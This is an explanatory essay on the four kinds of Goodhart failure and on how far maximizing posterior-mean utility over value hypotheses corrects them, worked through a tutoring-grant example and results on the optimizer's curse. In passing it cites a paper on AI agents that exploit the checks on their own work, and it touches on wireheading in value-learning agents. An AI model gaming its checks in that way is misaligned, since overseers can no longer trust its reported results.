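# Which Goodhart failures are removed by maximizing average utility over value hypotheses, and which remain

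## What are the four Goodhart failures, and what is posterior-mean maximization?

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure that has tracked something well to stop tracking it once people use it to guide their decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy and the statistical regularities that a central bank relies on when trying to control an economy. Later writers applied the law to many other problems. For example, researchers publish more papers with less in each when their department rewards publication counts, and teachers spend lessons on the test when a school system rewards test scores.

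Researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want from them) have argued for years about a proposed remedy from decision theory. The chooser does not know exactly what is valuable, so it uses the evidence to assign probabilities to several hypotheses about value, then takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. Whether this helps depends on which failure has occurred, because "Goodhart's law" covers at least four.

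Suppose a charitable foundation has money for one tutoring programme and a hundred applicants. It wants lasting learning, meaning what pupils will still know and be able to do some years from now, but nobody can observe that when the decision is made. Each applicant has run a pilot with tests before and after, and in the past, programmes with larger test gains have tended to leave pupils knowing more in the long run. So the foundation ranks the applicants by pilot gain. Lasting learning is the true value, V, which the chooser wants but cannot observe directly. Pilot gain is the proxy, U, a measurable score that has so far been correlated with true value and that the chooser uses to choose. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) points out that proxies can fall short in several ways: they may leave out features that matter, weigh the right features wrongly, or measure something that is only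 correlated with the thing wanted. A test gain probably does some of each.

### Four mechanisms under one name

Scott Garrabrant distinguished the four failures in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats them more formally.

Regressional failure is the mildest and the most common. Each pilot gain U is the lasting gain V plus an error X, so U = V + X. The error comes from anything in the pilot unrelated to lasting learning, such as a keen class, an easy version of the test or a good week. The errors may well average out to zero over all hundred programmes, but not at the top of the list. A large sum usually has two large parts, so the programme with the highest pilot gain probably owes it to both real quality and luck. By picking that programme, the foundation also picks favourable error, so the pilot gain overstates the lasting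 gain. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that regressional failure affects every inexact measure.

Extremal failure happens when the relationship between proxy and true value breaks down at scores far outside the range where it was observed. Among ordinary tutoring programmes, more practice goes with more learning. But the programme with the largest score gain drills children on past papers for four hours every evening, and they master the format, come to hate the subject and forget most of it within a year. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the true relationship stays the same everywhere, but the chooser has fitted too simple a curve, such as a straight line, because the bends were too slight to notice in the observed range. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some point,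 as it does for a wind gauge when the wind exceeds what the gauge can register.

Garrabrant uses an example to distinguish regressional from extremal failure. Suppose the programmes' scores, U, and true values, V, follow a bivariate normal distribution and are positively correlated. The expected true value then rises linearly with the score, without limit. In the case of the lucky pilots it rises more slowly than the score, so regressional failure is present. Extremal failure is absent, since a higher score always means a higher expected value. Now suppose that only points inside a large circle can exist, so U² + V² must be below some bound. A chooser who samples a few points and takes the one with the highest U still does well. A chooser who samples an enormous number ends up near the point on the circle where U is at its maximum and V is zero. A point whose score is 80 per cent of the circle's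 radius can have a true value of up to 60 per cent of the radius, but at 99 per cent the limit is about 14 per cent. The correlation among ordinary points is the same as before, but with that much search the boundary determines which point is chosen.

Causal failure comes from acting to change the score, whereas the first two failures need only selection by score. A proxy can correlate with the true value because the true value causes it, or because something else causes both. In either case, raising the proxy by another route does not raise the true value. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. The foundation makes the same mistake if it picks a decent programme and then pays for ten weeks of coaching in exam technique to raise its scores. The scores then rise because pupils have become better at eliminating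 wrong multiple-choice answers, not because they have learned more of the subject.

Sampling a high-scoring case instead of producing one tests for causal failure, because causal failure disappears under sampling and the other failures may not. If the foundation had drawn at random from the programmes that reached a high score without coaching, it would have got pupils who had, on average, learned more, because the old correlation applies to them. Manheim and Garrabrant add that causal failure can occur even when the chooser has misunderstood nothing. An engineer with a perfectly accurate map of wind speeds can build so many windmills in the windiest valley that the wind there drops.

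Adversarial failure occurs when another agent with its own aims knows which score the foundation uses and arranges for high scores to go with what it wants. In the tutoring case, some providers have seen the test and want the grant, so they teach the forty questions on it, and their pilots rise sharply in the ranking.

A small model by Manheim and Garrabrant shows how little such an agent has to control. The foundation's score is again its goal plus an unrelated part X. A provider moves first and favours cases in which the product of its own goal and X is large. If X is negative as often as positive, that product carries no information about the provider's goal over all possible cases, because two large negative numbers also multiply to a large positive one. But the foundation then selects for high scores and so keeps cases with a high X, and among those a large product does mean that the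 provider gets what it wants. A foundation can also create its own adversaries by paying providers for every point gained. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

No purely statistical test can identify adversarial failure, because the other agent works through luck, extremes or causes, as in the other three failures. Adversarial failure differs in that it depends on what the other agent knows. Garrabrant suggests that keeping the score secret can work against opponents of ordinary ability. Secrecy does not help against a lucky pilot, a brutal drilling regime or the foundation's own coaching. In *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that "adversarial" is a very broad class, and that its definition refers to agents while the other definitions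 are statistical, which makes it hard to show that the four exclude one another. Manheim replied that failures with several agents are fundamentally single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

In *Robust Delegation* (2018), Abram Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as search becomes more powerful, the failures appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. With five applicants, the foundation already has to worry about luck, but it probably needs a much longer list before it meets the four-hours-an-evening regime.

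Other writers use the labels more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit the checks on their own work, defines regressional failure as a correlation that weakens under pressure, and gives the example of code that is fast but unmaintainable. On Garrabrant's definitions, that is closer to extremal failure, because regressional failure doesn't require the correlation to weaken. If the proxy and the true value are jointly normal, for example, the same straight line gives the expected true value however high the proxy goes.

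### The average over value hypotheses

The remedy needs a few more terms. Evidence, for the foundation, is everything it knows about the programmes when it chooses: the pilot gains, the size of each pilot, the fate of earlier pupils. A value hypothesis is one candidate account of how valuable each action is, and it attaches a number, a utility, to every programme the foundation might fund. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, its probability before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The results are the posterior probabilities, or the posterior for short. The posterior-mean utility of an action a is

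M(a) = P(h₁ | e) · u₁(a) + P(h₂ | e) · u₂(a) + … ,

where e is the evidence, P(h₁ | e) is the posterior probability of the first hypothesis and u₁(a) is the utility of a if that hypothesis is true. Posterior-mean maximization is the rule of taking the action with the largest M.

Suppose the foundation has a shortlist of two. Sprint works through past papers and had the larger pilot gain. Workshop has pupils explain problems to one another and had a smaller one. The foundation considers two hypotheses, that test gains carry over into later years and that gains from test practice fade. In months of lasting learning per pupil, the utilities are these:

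| | Sprint | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Gains carry over | 10 | 6 |
| Gains from practice fade | 1 | 5 |

The foundation is initially 70 per cent confident that gains carry over. At that confidence, Sprint averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and Workshop averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7, so under the rule the foundation picks Sprint. A follow-up study then finds that earlier pupils who had practised on past papers had lost their advantage two years later. The foundation estimates that this result had a 20 per cent chance if gains carry over and an 80 per cent chance if they fade. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which rescale to posteriors of about 0.37 that gains carry over and 0.63 that they fade. Sprint's average falls to 4.3 and Workshop's to 5.4, so the foundation now picks Workshop.

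The choice depends on the size of the stakes as well as the probabilities. If heavy test practice put children off the subject, so that Sprint set them back 11 months under the second hypothesis instead of moving them forward one, Workshop would have won before the follow-up, with an average of 5.7 months to Sprint's 3.7. Sprint would have won only if the chance that gains carry over were above 80 per cent.

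Workshop gets the whole grant, even though the first hypothesis still has a probability of 0.37 after the follow-up. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, makes the general point that a hypothesis's weight sets the rate at which the rule trades losses under that hypothesis against gains under the others. Maximizing the average can therefore produce a total loss under a hypothesis with a modest weight if the gains under the others are large enough.

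Daniel Dewey proposed a rule of this kind for artificial agents in 2011. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Value Learning*, he suggests giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on the agent's history, instead of a single function fixed in advance. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, work through the example of a chess-playing agent that does not know which positions count as wins. It starts with a prior over utility functions. When it reaches a position and receives a reward, it assigns probability zero to every function that would have given that position a different reward, and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one. The agent is also unsure what its moves will lead to, so Everitt and Hutter sum over possible outcomes as well as utility functions. The utilities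 in the tutoring table are sums of this kind, calculated in advance.

The proxy itself can also be evidence about value. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) considers a robot whose designer wrote a reward function with one training environment in mind. The robot assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour where they tested them, so the probability of a designer writing a given function rises exponentially with the true reward that the resulting behaviour would earn in the training environment. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior over what the designer wanted. By the same reasoning, the foundation's habit of ranking by test gain is evidence of what its trustees value among the kinds of programme they had seen when they adopted the habit, but only weak evidence about programmes unlike those.

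In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot treats each function as independent evidence about the true one. The robot then maximizes expected reward under the posterior, which is equivalent to planning with the posterior mean of the candidate reward functions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) contains the same equivalence for agents that keep learning what to value as they act. The equivalence follows from the form of M. In the tutoring table, for example, one can average the two rows first, which gives 4.3 and 5.4, and then pick the larger number.

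The rule replaces one score with another, which worries Demski. If maximizing a single roughly correct function is unsafe, it is not obvious why maximizing a weighted mixture of such functions should be safe. The mixture may be closer to the truth and hold up under more pressure, but Demski considers that a difference of degree. However, a sensible posterior reflects what the chooser knows about the faults of the proxy U, so M already accounts for some of them. How far it does so depends on what the hypotheses contain, and differs from one failure to the next.

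### Overestimated, or badly chosen

Complaints about Goodhart failures often conflate two questions. One is whether the chosen option is overestimated, meaning that its score exceeds the true value one should expect of it. The other is whether the same evidence, properly weighed, would have favoured another option. Either can be true without the other.

If all hundred pilots are equally noisy, and true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the top-scoring programme is overestimated but is still the best bet. Correcting for the noise lowers all the high scores without changing the ranking. The advice in *Goodhart Taxonomy* to keep choosing the largest proxy value when regressional failure is the only problem applies in this setting. The setting also explains why the critic on LessWrong doubted that regressional failure belongs under Goodhart's law, because the measure was imperfect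 before anyone used it to choose, and it is no worse a guide at the top of the range than in the middle.

In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a huge overestimate causes only a small loss. True values follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and each score is the true value plus or minus ten, with even odds. An option that scores 11 is almost certainly worth about 1, and an option that scores −8 is worth about 2. Anyone who picks the highest score and takes it at face value will overestimate the option's value by ten. The loss is small because the chosen option is still the best of the roughly half that got the plus sign. With a hundred options, the best of all would be worth about 2.5 on average, and the best of fifty about 2.2. A Bayesian correction recovers nearly all of this difference, because the sign of the error is clear from the score.

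The loss is larger when noise varies from option to option. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, modelled this case in its *AISC team report* (2023). The team gave every action a normally distributed error, chose the typical size of that error at random for each action, and calculated the expected true value at each score. Expected value was highest at modest scores and sank back towards the average of the prior at very high ones, because an enormous score was mostly a sign of a noisy measurement. The foundation's pilot with nine pupils and a spectacular gain is an example. Garrabrant's advice to take the top score anyway fails here, even though the only error is random.

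A chooser can also go wrong without overestimating anything. Suppose the test doesn't cover writing, so a programme that teaches writing superbly scores 3, although the pupils' essays in its application file would support an 8. The foundation instead funds a programme that scores 5 and is worth 5. It has passed over the better programme, even though the evidence for choosing that programme was already in the file.

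"Worse" needs a point of comparison too, and Neth defines two. Ideal proxy loss is how much worse the outcome of maximizing the proxy is than the best feasible outcome, and actual proxy loss is how much worse it is than the status quo. A foundation can have a positive ideal loss and a negative actual loss, which means that it did less well than it could have but better than if it had funded nobody. A third standard judges the choice by the evidence the foundation had. By that standard, the foundation is at fault for ignoring essays on its own desk, but not for failing to pick a programme whose merits nobody could have known.

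By that standard, posterior-mean maximization cannot choose badly as long as the posterior correctly reflects the evidence, because the rule is to take the option with the highest expected value. The guarantee is lost if the posterior is poor, and it can also be lost if realizability fails, meaning that none of the hypotheses under consideration is true. If the foundation had never considered that gains from practice might fade, the follow-up study could not have shifted any probability to that hypothesis, and Sprint would have won with an average of 10.

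## Why does averaging remove the overestimate caused by picking the best score?

The optimizer's curse is the disappointment that comes with regressional failure. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that picking the option with the highest estimate is enough to cause it, even when the estimates aren't biased towards optimism.

### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, there are three options, all worth exactly zero. The chooser gets one estimate of each, with normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many repetitions. But the chooser picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. So the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment grows with the number of options. Russell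 and Norvig put it at about two standard deviations for thirty options, in a textbook passage quoted in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the option that is truly best then often has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's original figures showed it weakening too fast because of an error in their simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. Separation is the gap between neighbouring true values, measured in standard deviations of the estimate.

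| Separation | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a separation of 1.0, the chooser finds the best option almost three-quarters of the time but still overestimates it by about half a standard deviation.

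A short argument in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that this happens with any unbiased estimates, normal or not. Let k be the option with the highest score and m the option that is really best. Since k came top, U(k) is at least U(m). Since m is really best, V(k) is at most V(m). Therefore

V(k) − U(k) ≤ V(m) − U(m).

The right-hand side averages zero because m is the same option whatever the scores are, and its score is unbiased. The left-hand side, the chooser's surprise, therefore averages zero or less. It averages exactly zero only if m always has the top score.

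Even a single option can lead to an overestimate if the chooser can reject it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study language models that propose changes to their own instructions and keep the ones that score better. Suppose a change has a true effect of −1, its measured effect has a standard deviation of 1, and the model accepts it only if the measured effect is positive. The model accepts such a change about 16 per cent of the time, and when it does, the measured effect is too high by 1.53 on average.

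### Why the posterior mean escapes

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the estimates with a prior by Bayes' rule, and to rank the options by posterior mean. They call this "disciplined skepticism". It works exactly if the chooser's probabilities match the world: true values have to turn up as often as the prior implies, and each piece of evidence as often as the hypotheses imply. (If the prior is wrong, the guarantee lapses.)

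Write e for the evidence, a* for the option the chooser picks after seeing it, and E[ ] for the average over all the true values and all the evidence that could arise. The result is that

E[V(a*) − M(a*)] = 0.

The proof starts with a fixed body of evidence e. Under the matching assumption, the posterior probabilities equal the real frequencies of the hypotheses among the cases where e occurs. M(a) is therefore the average true value of a in those cases, written E[V(a) | e]. This holds for each option, whether or not anyone picks it.

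Now the chooser picks. The pick depends only on e, so in all the cases with this e it is the same option, say Workshop. Workshop's average true value in those cases is M(Workshop), so E[V(a*) | e] = M(a*), and the average surprise given e is zero. The same goes for every other e. The overall average surprise is the average of these averages, and an average of zeros is zero. Taking an average in two stages like this is called iterated expectation:

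E[V(a*) − M(a*)] = E[ E[V(a*) − M(a*) | e] ] = E[0] = 0.

We can check this by hand using the tutoring foundation's two-programme shortlist. The foundation starts 70 per cent confident that gains carry over. It chooses a programme after a follow-up study that has an 80 per cent chance of pointing to the true hypothesis, whichever that is.

| Study finds that the advantage | Gains really | Probability | Foundation picks | M of the pick | V of the pick |
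|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lasted | carry over | 0.56 | Sprint | 9.13 | 10 |
| lasted | fade | 0.06 | Sprint | 9.13 | 1 |
| vanished | carry over | 0.14 | Workshop | 5.37 | 6 |
| vanished | fade | 0.24 | Workshop | 5.37 | 5 |

Weighted by the probabilities, the last two columns both average 7.70 months. The foundation can still be badly disappointed, since 6% of the time it expects nine months from Sprint and gets one. But 56% of the time it expects a little over nine months and gets ten, and these small surpluses offset the rare large shortfalls.

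The proof works for any way of picking a* that depends only on e. The foundation could pick the programme with the lowest M, or the one whose name comes first in the alphabet, and its forecast for the pick would still be right on average. But if a trustee with private knowledge of the providers makes the pick while the foundation forecasts from the application files alone, the pick can vary between cases with the same file, and the second step of the proof fails.

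The forecast is also calibrated, meaning that the surprises average zero at each level of the forecast. M(a*) depends only on e, so one can average over just the bodies of evidence that lead to a forecast of, say, 9, and the surprises still average zero. High forecasts are therefore no more biased than low ones.

Picking the highest U favours options with a positive error, because a high U is itself a sign of a positive error. M already accounts for everything the evidence reveals about the error. The remaining error averages zero whatever the evidence is, so ranking by M can't select for it. For this overestimate, that answers a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, who objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates, leaving the chooser with the same problem. Demski's worry about replacing one score with another is similar.

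The optimizer's curse is consistent with iterated expectation, because that rule applies to expected values given the evidence and a raw score is only an estimate of such a value. A reader of *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reported being confused for a long while because the curse seemed to break the rule.

### A worked case with normal distributions

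Suppose the true values of the foundation's applicants follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that zero is the average applicant. Each pilot adds a normally distributed error with variance 4. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the prior mean and the score, where each weight is one divided by the variance. The prior mean gets weight 1 and a score x gets weight 1/4, so

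M = (1 × 0 + ¼ × x) / (1 + ¼) = x/5.

The foundation treats a fifth of any difference from the average as real and attributes the rest to luck, an adjustment called shrinkage. If the noise variance is σ² instead of 4, the fraction treated as real is 1/(1 + σ²).

Scores have variance 1 + 4 = 5, so their standard deviation is about 2.24. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten pilots has an average score of 3.44. A fifth of that is 0.69. By the theorem, the programme's true value also averages 0.69, so a foundation that treated the score as the true value would overestimate it by 2.75 on average.

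The score and the posterior mean are unbiased in different senses. The score is unbiased given the true value, so programmes truly worth 2 score 2 on average. The posterior mean is unbiased given the data, so programmes that score 10 are forecast to be worth 2, and their true values do average 2. But programmes that score 10 are not worth 10 on average, and programmes truly worth 2 get posterior means that average only 0.4. An excellent provider could fairly complain that the foundation's method underrates excellent providers. However, the foundation knows the scores and not the true values, so it needs the forecast that is unbiased given the scores. Smith and Winkler make this point under the name of proper conditioning.

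An estimate M of a true value V can be unbiased in both senses only if it is perfect. If the average of M given V is V, then the average of M × V equals the average of V². If the average of V given M is M, then the average of M × V also equals the average of M². The average of (M − V)² is the average of M², minus twice the average of M × V, plus the average of V². These three averages are equal when both conditions hold, so the total is zero and M must equal V every time.

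*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises a puzzle about very wide priors. Under such a prior, shrinkage almost vanishes and the posterior mean is nearly equal to the raw score, yet only the posterior mean is free of the curse. Part of the answer is that the raw score has little of the curse left if true values really are that widely spread. With a prior variance of 100 instead of 1 and the same noise, the best of ten scores overstates the true value by about 0.60 instead of 2.75, because the differences between programmes are so large that luck seldom decides which comes top.

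### Why being the best of ten makes no difference

Many statisticians object that the foundation shrinks the winning score by the same four fifths it would use for a programme picked at random. They think the winner of ten deserves more suspicion.

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, so it is the same for any quantity "whether it was chosen in advance or selected in the light of the data". Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, write this as an equation. The winner's expected true value given all the scores is the same as its expected true value given all the scores and the fact that its score is the highest, because anyone who has all the scores can already see which is the highest. Lu and Deng also show that, for someone who keeps only the winner's score, learning that it was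 the highest can change the expected true value if the options' true values or errors are related to one another.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, simulated the case above, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 4. Each of 1,000 runs had ten true values and a score for each. Senn picked one of the ten at random in 500 runs and the one with the highest score in the other 500, then fitted a straight line to each group to predict true value from score. In theory, the slope should be 0.2. It was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners, a difference that Senn attributes to chance. The winners had higher scores and higher true values than the random picks, but they lay along the same line.

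The winner's score is discounted more in absolute terms because it is higher. The best of a thousand pilots would average a score of about 7.2 and a forecast of about 1.4, a discount of 5.8, compared with 2.75 for the best of ten. The foundation therefore doesn't need to add a separate penalty for the larger field.

*Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains why the other nine scores don't matter when the chooser knows the prior exactly. Such a chooser knows as much as someone who has already measured thousands of treatments with enormous samples, so nine more noisy scores add almost nothing. If the chooser has to learn the prior from the applicants themselves, the other scores do matter.

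Some kinds of selection need a correction, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) contains a theorem that distinguishes them from those that don't. No correction is needed if the selection keeps or drops whole cases, each a true value together with its score, based only on the score. For a score that passes, this raises the probability of every possible true value by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. But a company does need a correction if it estimates the size of a change from only those experiments that passed its launch criteria.

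Senn has a similar example, in which one treatment gets 200 measurements, someone splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and the analyst sees only the highest of the ten averages. The foundation would face the same problem if a provider ran ten pilots of one programme and submitted only the best. With a noise variance of 4, that pilot would overstate the programme's value by about 3.1 on average, and x/5 would be the wrong formula because it applies to an ordinary pilot. The theorem still holds if the foundation knows how the provider selected the pilot, includes that in its evidence, and uses the probability of getting x as the best of ten.

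### When the correction changes the choice

Dividing every score by 5 doesn't change the ranking of equally noisy pilots, but when some pilots are noisier than others, their scores shrink by different amounts and the ranking can change. Suppose one programme had a large pilot, with noise variance 0.25, and scored 2. Another had a small pilot, with noise variance 2, and scored 3. The first score is multiplied by 1/1.25, which gives 1.6, and the second by 1/3, which gives 1.0. A foundation that ranks by raw score funds the second programme, which is worse than the first by 0.6 on average.

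Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. Nine others have labels that are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so the box labeled 60 is a worse choice than the box labeled 50.

The theorem implies that ranking by M can't do worse on average than ranking by score, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* contains the argument. Let k be the option with the highest M and j the option with the highest score. The chooser picks both from the evidence, so the theorem applies to both, and

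E[V(k)] − E[V(j)] = E[M(k) − M(j)].

M(k) is never smaller than M(j), by the definition of k, so the difference is never negative. It is positive whenever the two methods sometimes disagree about which option is better.

Shrinkage can also change the choice when all the new options are equally noisy, if the alternative is something familiar. Suppose the foundation could instead renew a programme that it knows from long experience to be worth 1. The best of ten pilots has an average score of 3.44 but an average forecast of only 0.69, so the foundation should usually renew. Hu and Tang give a general rule for accepting a change to something that already works. With normal distributions and independent errors, the measured gain should exceed −μ × (noise variance) / (variance of true effects), where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change. If μ is −1, true effects have variance 1 and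 the noise variance is 4, a change has to score more than 4 above the existing version before one should expect it to help.

### What the chooser still loses

The best of the ten programmes is worth 1.54 on average, because true values have a standard deviation of 1. The programme that the foundation funds is worth 0.69. The foundation loses the other 0.85 because the pilots are too noisy to show which programme is best, not because of overestimation. This figure matches the 0.85 in Smith and Winkler's example only by coincidence. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, calls this kind of loss regret, separates it from the overestimate of the selected option, and argues that the right correction depends on which of the two the decision maker cares about.

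Averaging removes the overestimate at any level of noise. Only better evidence reduces the regret, as the normal case shows for ten applicants:

| Noise variance | Average score of the winner | Its forecast and average true value | Overestimate if taken at face value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

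The foundation's two-programme shortlist also has regret. If the foundation knew for certain whether gains carry over, it would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 months. It averages 7.7 months with the follow-up study and 7.3 without it.

Hu and Tang's experiments show the same split between forecasts and choices. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and scores on a small set of test questions determined whether one of them replaced the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the candidates on 600 separate questions. With 16 test questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was 5.0 percentage points too high on average. Shrinking it by a factor estimated from the run's own data brought it to within 0.6 points of the advantage on the separate questions. Across 151 runs with 16 test questions, shrinking each accepted gain removed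 most of the average overstatement but left errors of between −8.5 and +5.8 points in particular settings. These errors remained because all the candidates in a round share part of their error, and comparing them with one another can't reveal it.

In a pre-registered comparison with 16 questions, a rule that accepted a change only if both its posterior mean and its measured gain were positive ended 2.1 points behind simply keeping whatever scored better, with a standard error of 1.1. The theorem's conditions did not hold there, because the formula assumes fresh questions each round and the runs reused the same ones. The current version's score therefore already contained luck from earlier rounds. Hu and Tang suggest that this leftover luck may make the simple rule more cautious, since a new version has to beat an inflated score.

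Using more test questions helped in some runs. In sorting questions by type, going from 16 test questions to 256 raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 points to 24.2 and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. On school mathematics problems, where no method gained more than about three points, the extra test questions made no detectable difference.

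## When does the correction for overestimation go wrong?

The posterior mean avoids the optimizer's curse when the agent's probabilities match the world. When they don't, E[V(a*) − M(a*)] = 0 still holds, but the average weights cases by the agent's probabilities rather than by how often they actually occur. The equation then shows only that the agent doesn't expect to be disappointed, which is true even if its beliefs are absurd.

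### A wrong noise level

In the earlier example of ten applicants, the true values have variance 1 and the pilots have noise variance 4. If the foundation believes the noise variance is 1, perhaps because it allowed for the small number of pupils but forgot that teachers and test papers vary too, it divides every score by 2 when it should divide by 5. The highest of the ten scores averages 3.44, so the foundation predicts an average true value of 1.72 for the top-scoring applicant, but the actual average is 0.69.

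Shrinking every score equally doesn't change the ranking, but the mistake matters when the foundation compares the winner with the familiar programme worth 1. Because of the mistake, it drops the familiar programme whenever the top score is above 2, about 87 per cent of the time. It should switch only when the top score is above 5, about 12 per cent of the time. The programmes it switches to are worth 0.75 on average.

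Overestimating the noise variance makes the foundation too pessimistic. If it believes the variance is 4 when it is really 1, the highest-scoring of ten programmes scores 2.18 on average, and the foundation predicts a value of 0.44 for a programme worth 1.09.

A foundation that believes the noise variance is 1 expects its scores to have a total variance of 2, but it will see a variance of about 5. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* recommends a check of this kind, which involves simulating data from the model and seeing whether the real data look unusual in comparison. The check reveals that the model is wrong, but not whether the error is in the variance of the true values or the variance of the noise, because the variance of the scores is the sum of the two. A foundation that trusts its noise figure will conclude that the true values have variance 4, multiply scores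 by 4/5, and predict 2.75 for the winner, which is worse than its earlier prediction.

Running the same pilots a second time would separate the two variances, because the noise changes between runs and the true values don't. The Meta researchers took 167 experiments that the company had repeated on fresh samples and compared three estimates from the first run with the result of the second. The average error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw estimate, 1.121 after shrinkage under a single normal prior, and 1.012 after a method that shrinks large effects less. The repeat runs were noisy too, so even perfect estimates of the true values would have shown some error.

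The single normal prior did worse than the more flexible one because some experiments had large true effects and it shrank their estimates too much. In the researchers' simulations, it could do worse than no correction at all when very large true effects were common enough, or when it pulled estimates towards zero but the true effects averaged well above zero.

### Options with something in common

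A foundation can get the noise and the overall spread of true values right and still overestimate its winner. For example, all ten applicants might use the same curriculum, so that if one is good, the others probably are too. Senn models this by drawing a group mean with variance 1 − γ², then drawing each true value around that mean with variance γ². Each true value still has a total variance of 1, so the distribution for any single programme is unchanged.

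The correction still overestimates the winner when the programmes' true values are correlated. With a noise variance of 4 and γ² = 1/2, the foundation, which assumes that the programmes are unrelated, divides by 5 as before and predicts an average value of 0.65 for the winner among ten programmes. The true value averages 0.36. Whatever the programmes share cannot help one of them beat the others, so the real differences between them are smaller than the foundation assumes, and noise has more influence on which one wins. The foundation would find no bias if it tested its rule on programmes picked at random.

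The remedy is to use all ten scores, since the other nine contain information about the group mean. This makes the forecast depend on things that didn't matter under independence. In Senn's illustration, the noise variance is 1/2, the top score is 3 and the other scores average 1. Under independence the estimate for the top option is 3/1.5 = 2, however many others there are. Under the two-step model, Senn's formula gives these estimates:

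| Variance within the group (γ²) | 2 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.12 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With γ² = 0, all the options have the same true value, and the top score is highest only because of noise. With a hundred options, the group mean is nearly certain to be close to 1, so the estimate is about 1 plus γ²/(γ² + 1/2) times the top option's lead of 2. If γ² is 0.75, the fraction is 0.6 and the estimate is nearly 2.2. This is higher than the estimate under independence because the option belongs to a group with a high mean.

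The chooser therefore needs to know γ², which is hard to estimate from the data. Scores within a group have variance γ² plus the noise variance, but an estimate of that sum from ten scores has a standard error of nearly half its size, and two scores provide almost no information. A single group also has only one mean, so it provides no evidence of how much groups differ from one another. Senn concludes that the prior has to supply the missing information, and that the chooser may find it hard to say what prior experience supports. The curriculum may also belong to a family of similar curricula, which would add another level with its own variance.

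### Does the winner need a second correction?

Senn's model is consistent with Dawid's principle that, once all the scores are known, learning which one is highest adds no information. Other statisticians have disputed whether the principle covers the cases that matter in practice.

Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, gives an example with students. Ability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a test adds noise of variance 1, and a college admits everyone who scores above zero. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, the same as if there had been no admission rule. A high-school teacher also makes predictions only from scores above zero, but Yekutieli models this case as if every student, however weak, eventually supplied such a score. The teacher should predict 0.10 from the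 same score of 1, because weak students make up a larger share of the teacher's cases than of the professor's.

In the professor's case, selection keeps or drops whole pairs of true value and score. The teacher's case resembles that of the provider who repeats a pilot until it looks good. People agree on both calculations but disagree about how to tell which case applies, and what to do if one can't tell.

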